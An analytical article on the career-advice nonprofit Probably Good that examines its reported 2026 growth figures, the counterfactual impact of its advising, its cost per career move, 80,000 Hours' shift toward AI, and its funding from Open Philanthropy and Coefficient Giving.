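In *We grew ~10x last year* (5 May 2026), Probably Good published highlights of an internal assessment covering about a year and a half, with a few months of the evaluation period still to run. It reported that it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their career plans. Over 380 people had taken more than 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating, attending events or learning a skill.

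For four of its measures, it also expressed the figure as a multiple of an earlier one, so we can estimate the earlier figure.

| Measure | Reported in May 2026 | Multiple | Implied starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into impactful careers | 85+ | 17 | about 5 |
| Job board clicks per year | 150,000+ | 38 | about 4,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29 | about 450 |
| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20 | about 450 |

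The multiples are large mainly because the starting points are small. Going from 450 newsletter subscribers to 13,000 is 29-fold growth, but the same gain would only slightly more than double a list of 10,000. The multiple for career moves is also very sensitive to luck because it starts from just five. An organization that expects five moves in a period might easily see two or nine, and 85 would then be 42 or nine times as many.

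Probably Good also did not say how long the earlier period was. The monthly rate of career moves rose 17-fold if that period lasted 18 months, as long as the assessed part of the new period, about 11-fold if it lasted a year, and slightly less than sixfold if it lasted six months.

Better counting may account for some of the rise. From October 2025, Probably Good repeatedly used its job board posts to ask people who had found work through the board to get in touch, and to ask employers to add its name to the "where did you hear about us?" question on their application forms. It wrote that hearing from people who found work helps it and its funders know whether the service works. Asking more often will turn up more successes even if the actual number stays the same. This could hardly explain a rise from five to 85 by itself, but it is another reason not to take the multiple literally.

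Open Philanthropy's grant came to $1 million a year, so if Probably Good spent it evenly, the 85 moves cost about $1.5 million, or $18,000 each. This estimate leaves out the plan changes and smaller steps, and assumes Probably Good caused every move. Whether $18,000 is a good price depends on what the 85 people do now and what they would have done otherwise. Probably Good did not publish a list of the jobs or a definition of an impactful career.

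### How many would have moved anyway?

The next day, the commenter SiobhanBall raised the second of these problems, asking how Probably Good thinks about counterfactual impact. The commenter wrote that it seemed hard to separate the outcomes Probably Good had caused from those that would have happened anyway, "particularly in a tough market".

Probably Good replied that its evidence comes from asking people how likely they were to change careers without its services, reading the notes they send, and looking at which services they used. It added that this was "very much a work in progress". It did not say whether the figure of 85 already included a discount for people who would have changed careers without help.

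Asking people is a reasonable start, but they have to guess about something that never happened. Someone who has just had free and friendly help may give the adviser too much credit. People may also give too little credit if they forget the article that first made them think about changing jobs. If an applicant follows the advice to talk to both Probably Good and 80,000 Hours and then changes careers, both organizations could count the move.

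None of these methods accounts for the other applicants for a job. Suppose a woman gets a job she would never have heard of without Probably Good. The employer would usually have hired somebody else, so the gain is the difference between the good she does in the job and the good the runner-up would have done there, plus whatever good the runner-up does in another job. When there are many strong applicants, that difference may be small.

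Employers can judge this better than job seekers can. In its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had surveyed 91 organizations about its own job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. In its headhunting, 80,000 Hours counts someone as a "strong new lead" only if the hiring manager contacted them and had not known about them before. These measures give better evidence of what would have happened otherwise than a count of referrals does, but they do not settle the question.

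Probably Good has some evidence of this kind, though only from individual cases. Aidan Alexander of the animal welfare group FarmKind thanked it in a comment on the May post because FarmKind's first hire had discovered FarmKind through Probably Good. Such an introduction is likely to matter for a new organization that few people know about.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

While Probably Good was expanding, 80,000 Hours, whose gaps it had set out to fill, narrowed its focus. In the same half-year update, 80,000 Hours announced a new edition of its career guide, with two added chapters explaining AI's effects on the job market and why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society". It had 50 staff, including 12 in advising, headhunting and the job board. AI has become its main subject but not its only one, since in 2026 its *Open position* still advertised for advisers to help people who work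 on "the world's most pressing problems", in the plural.

The change follows from the view Todd defended in 2020 that advisers should promote what they think matters most. It also strengthened the case for a second organization. Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) described Probably Good as "an increasingly valuable resource" for young professionals interested in global health and animal welfare, now that 80,000 Hours focused primarily on AI safety. This judgement is about the need for advice. Someone who wants to work on malaria has fewer places to find it than in 2020, which makes good advice more valuable but doesn't show how good Probably Good's advice is.

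When asked in May 2026 how it differed from other career organizations, Probably Good again pointed to its breadth, this time in services as well as in causes and audiences. It had published an article on farmed animals that February, and in May it published one on problems that advanced AI could bring besides the well-known safety risks, such as institutions using AI to entrench their power.

### What the funder thought

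The funder, then still called Open Philanthropy, was cautious at first. In March 2025, Basnak and Snowden wrote in *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers program* that it was too early to say how its grants for career support had gone. They described the grants to High Impact Medicine and High Impact Professionals as ways to reach doctors and mid-career professionals, and the grant to Probably Good as a bet on a broad approach that could grow more easily and focused more on students. The program had put about 13% of its money into careers and 71% into raising donations, where results are relatively easy to measure.

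A year later the funder was more confident. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reported that its careers grantees had together exceeded expectations in 2025, including on career changes and changes of plan. It did not give separate results for Probably Good, and its open questions included how much to value different types of career shift. The funder hoped to see about 1,000 career changes a year across all its grantees within three to five years. Probably Good's 85 career changes in a year and a half average about 57 a year, so it would have to grow much more to supply a large part of that total.

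Coefficient Giving used the story of Miri Muntean to show what career advice can do. Muntean was a consultant in her mid-twenties when she found Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship in late 2021. She had expected to contribute mainly by earning money and donating it, and perhaps to start an organization later in life. The guide helped her decide to apply to the Charity Entrepreneurship program, which trains people to found charities. After finishing the program in 2024, she used a seed grant to co-found the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public clinics.

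In 2025 the charity helped the Nigerian state of Katsina pass a policy that allows domestic funding for contraceptives. In 2026 it was extending its work to another 750 public health facilities. Coefficient Giving expects this to protect more than 60,000 couples and save over 100 lives in a year.

If the forecast is roughly right, one reader like Muntean could justify much of what Probably Good has spent. Her case also shows convincingly how an article can change a career, because she describes what she believed before reading it and what she did afterwards. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the funder chose it as a success. The incubator also deserves some of the credit, because it trained her and gave her the seed money. Three of the four people profiled in the article went through the same program.

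Nonprofit entrepreneurship was one of the two profiles on the founders' unfinished first website. Muntean read it before Probably Good had any employees, so her charity is a result of the Nevos' period. She founded it more than two years after reading the profile. A count of the career moves made in any one period will therefore miss some that result from that period's work and include some that result from earlier work.

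### Money and plans after May 2026

The $2 million grant was for two years from September 2024, so its renewal is important. Basnak and Snowden wrote that most of their grantees would probably have to shrink or close without the program's support, and that careers organizations were unlikely to raise much outside effective altruism. But they expected to spend about 65% of their future budget on renewals. The program then had nearly three times its usual funds for 2026 and planned multi-year support for its best grantees.

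Neither organization appears to have announced a renewal by early December 2026. In August, Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reported the results of an open call for proposals, which awarded about $13.1 million to 28 careers organizations. Probably Good is not among the recipients it named, but the list was incomplete, and the funder had described support for existing grantees as a separate part of its plans. The omission is therefore very weak evidence that Probably Good lost its funding.

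The open call does show that more organizations will be doing work similar to Probably Good's. Coefficient Giving had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474. It aimed to favour mid-career people and talent from poorer countries, because many existing services were for students. The winners included a careers platform in India and programs in Israel, Poland and four other European countries. In 2020 Sella Nevo had complained that people outside a few countries had little guidance, and local organizations are now providing some of it.

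In May, Probably Good planned to make advising more efficient, add more jobs to its job board and use paid and unpaid promotion to grow the newsletter faster. It does not appear to have announced a change of leadership since then.
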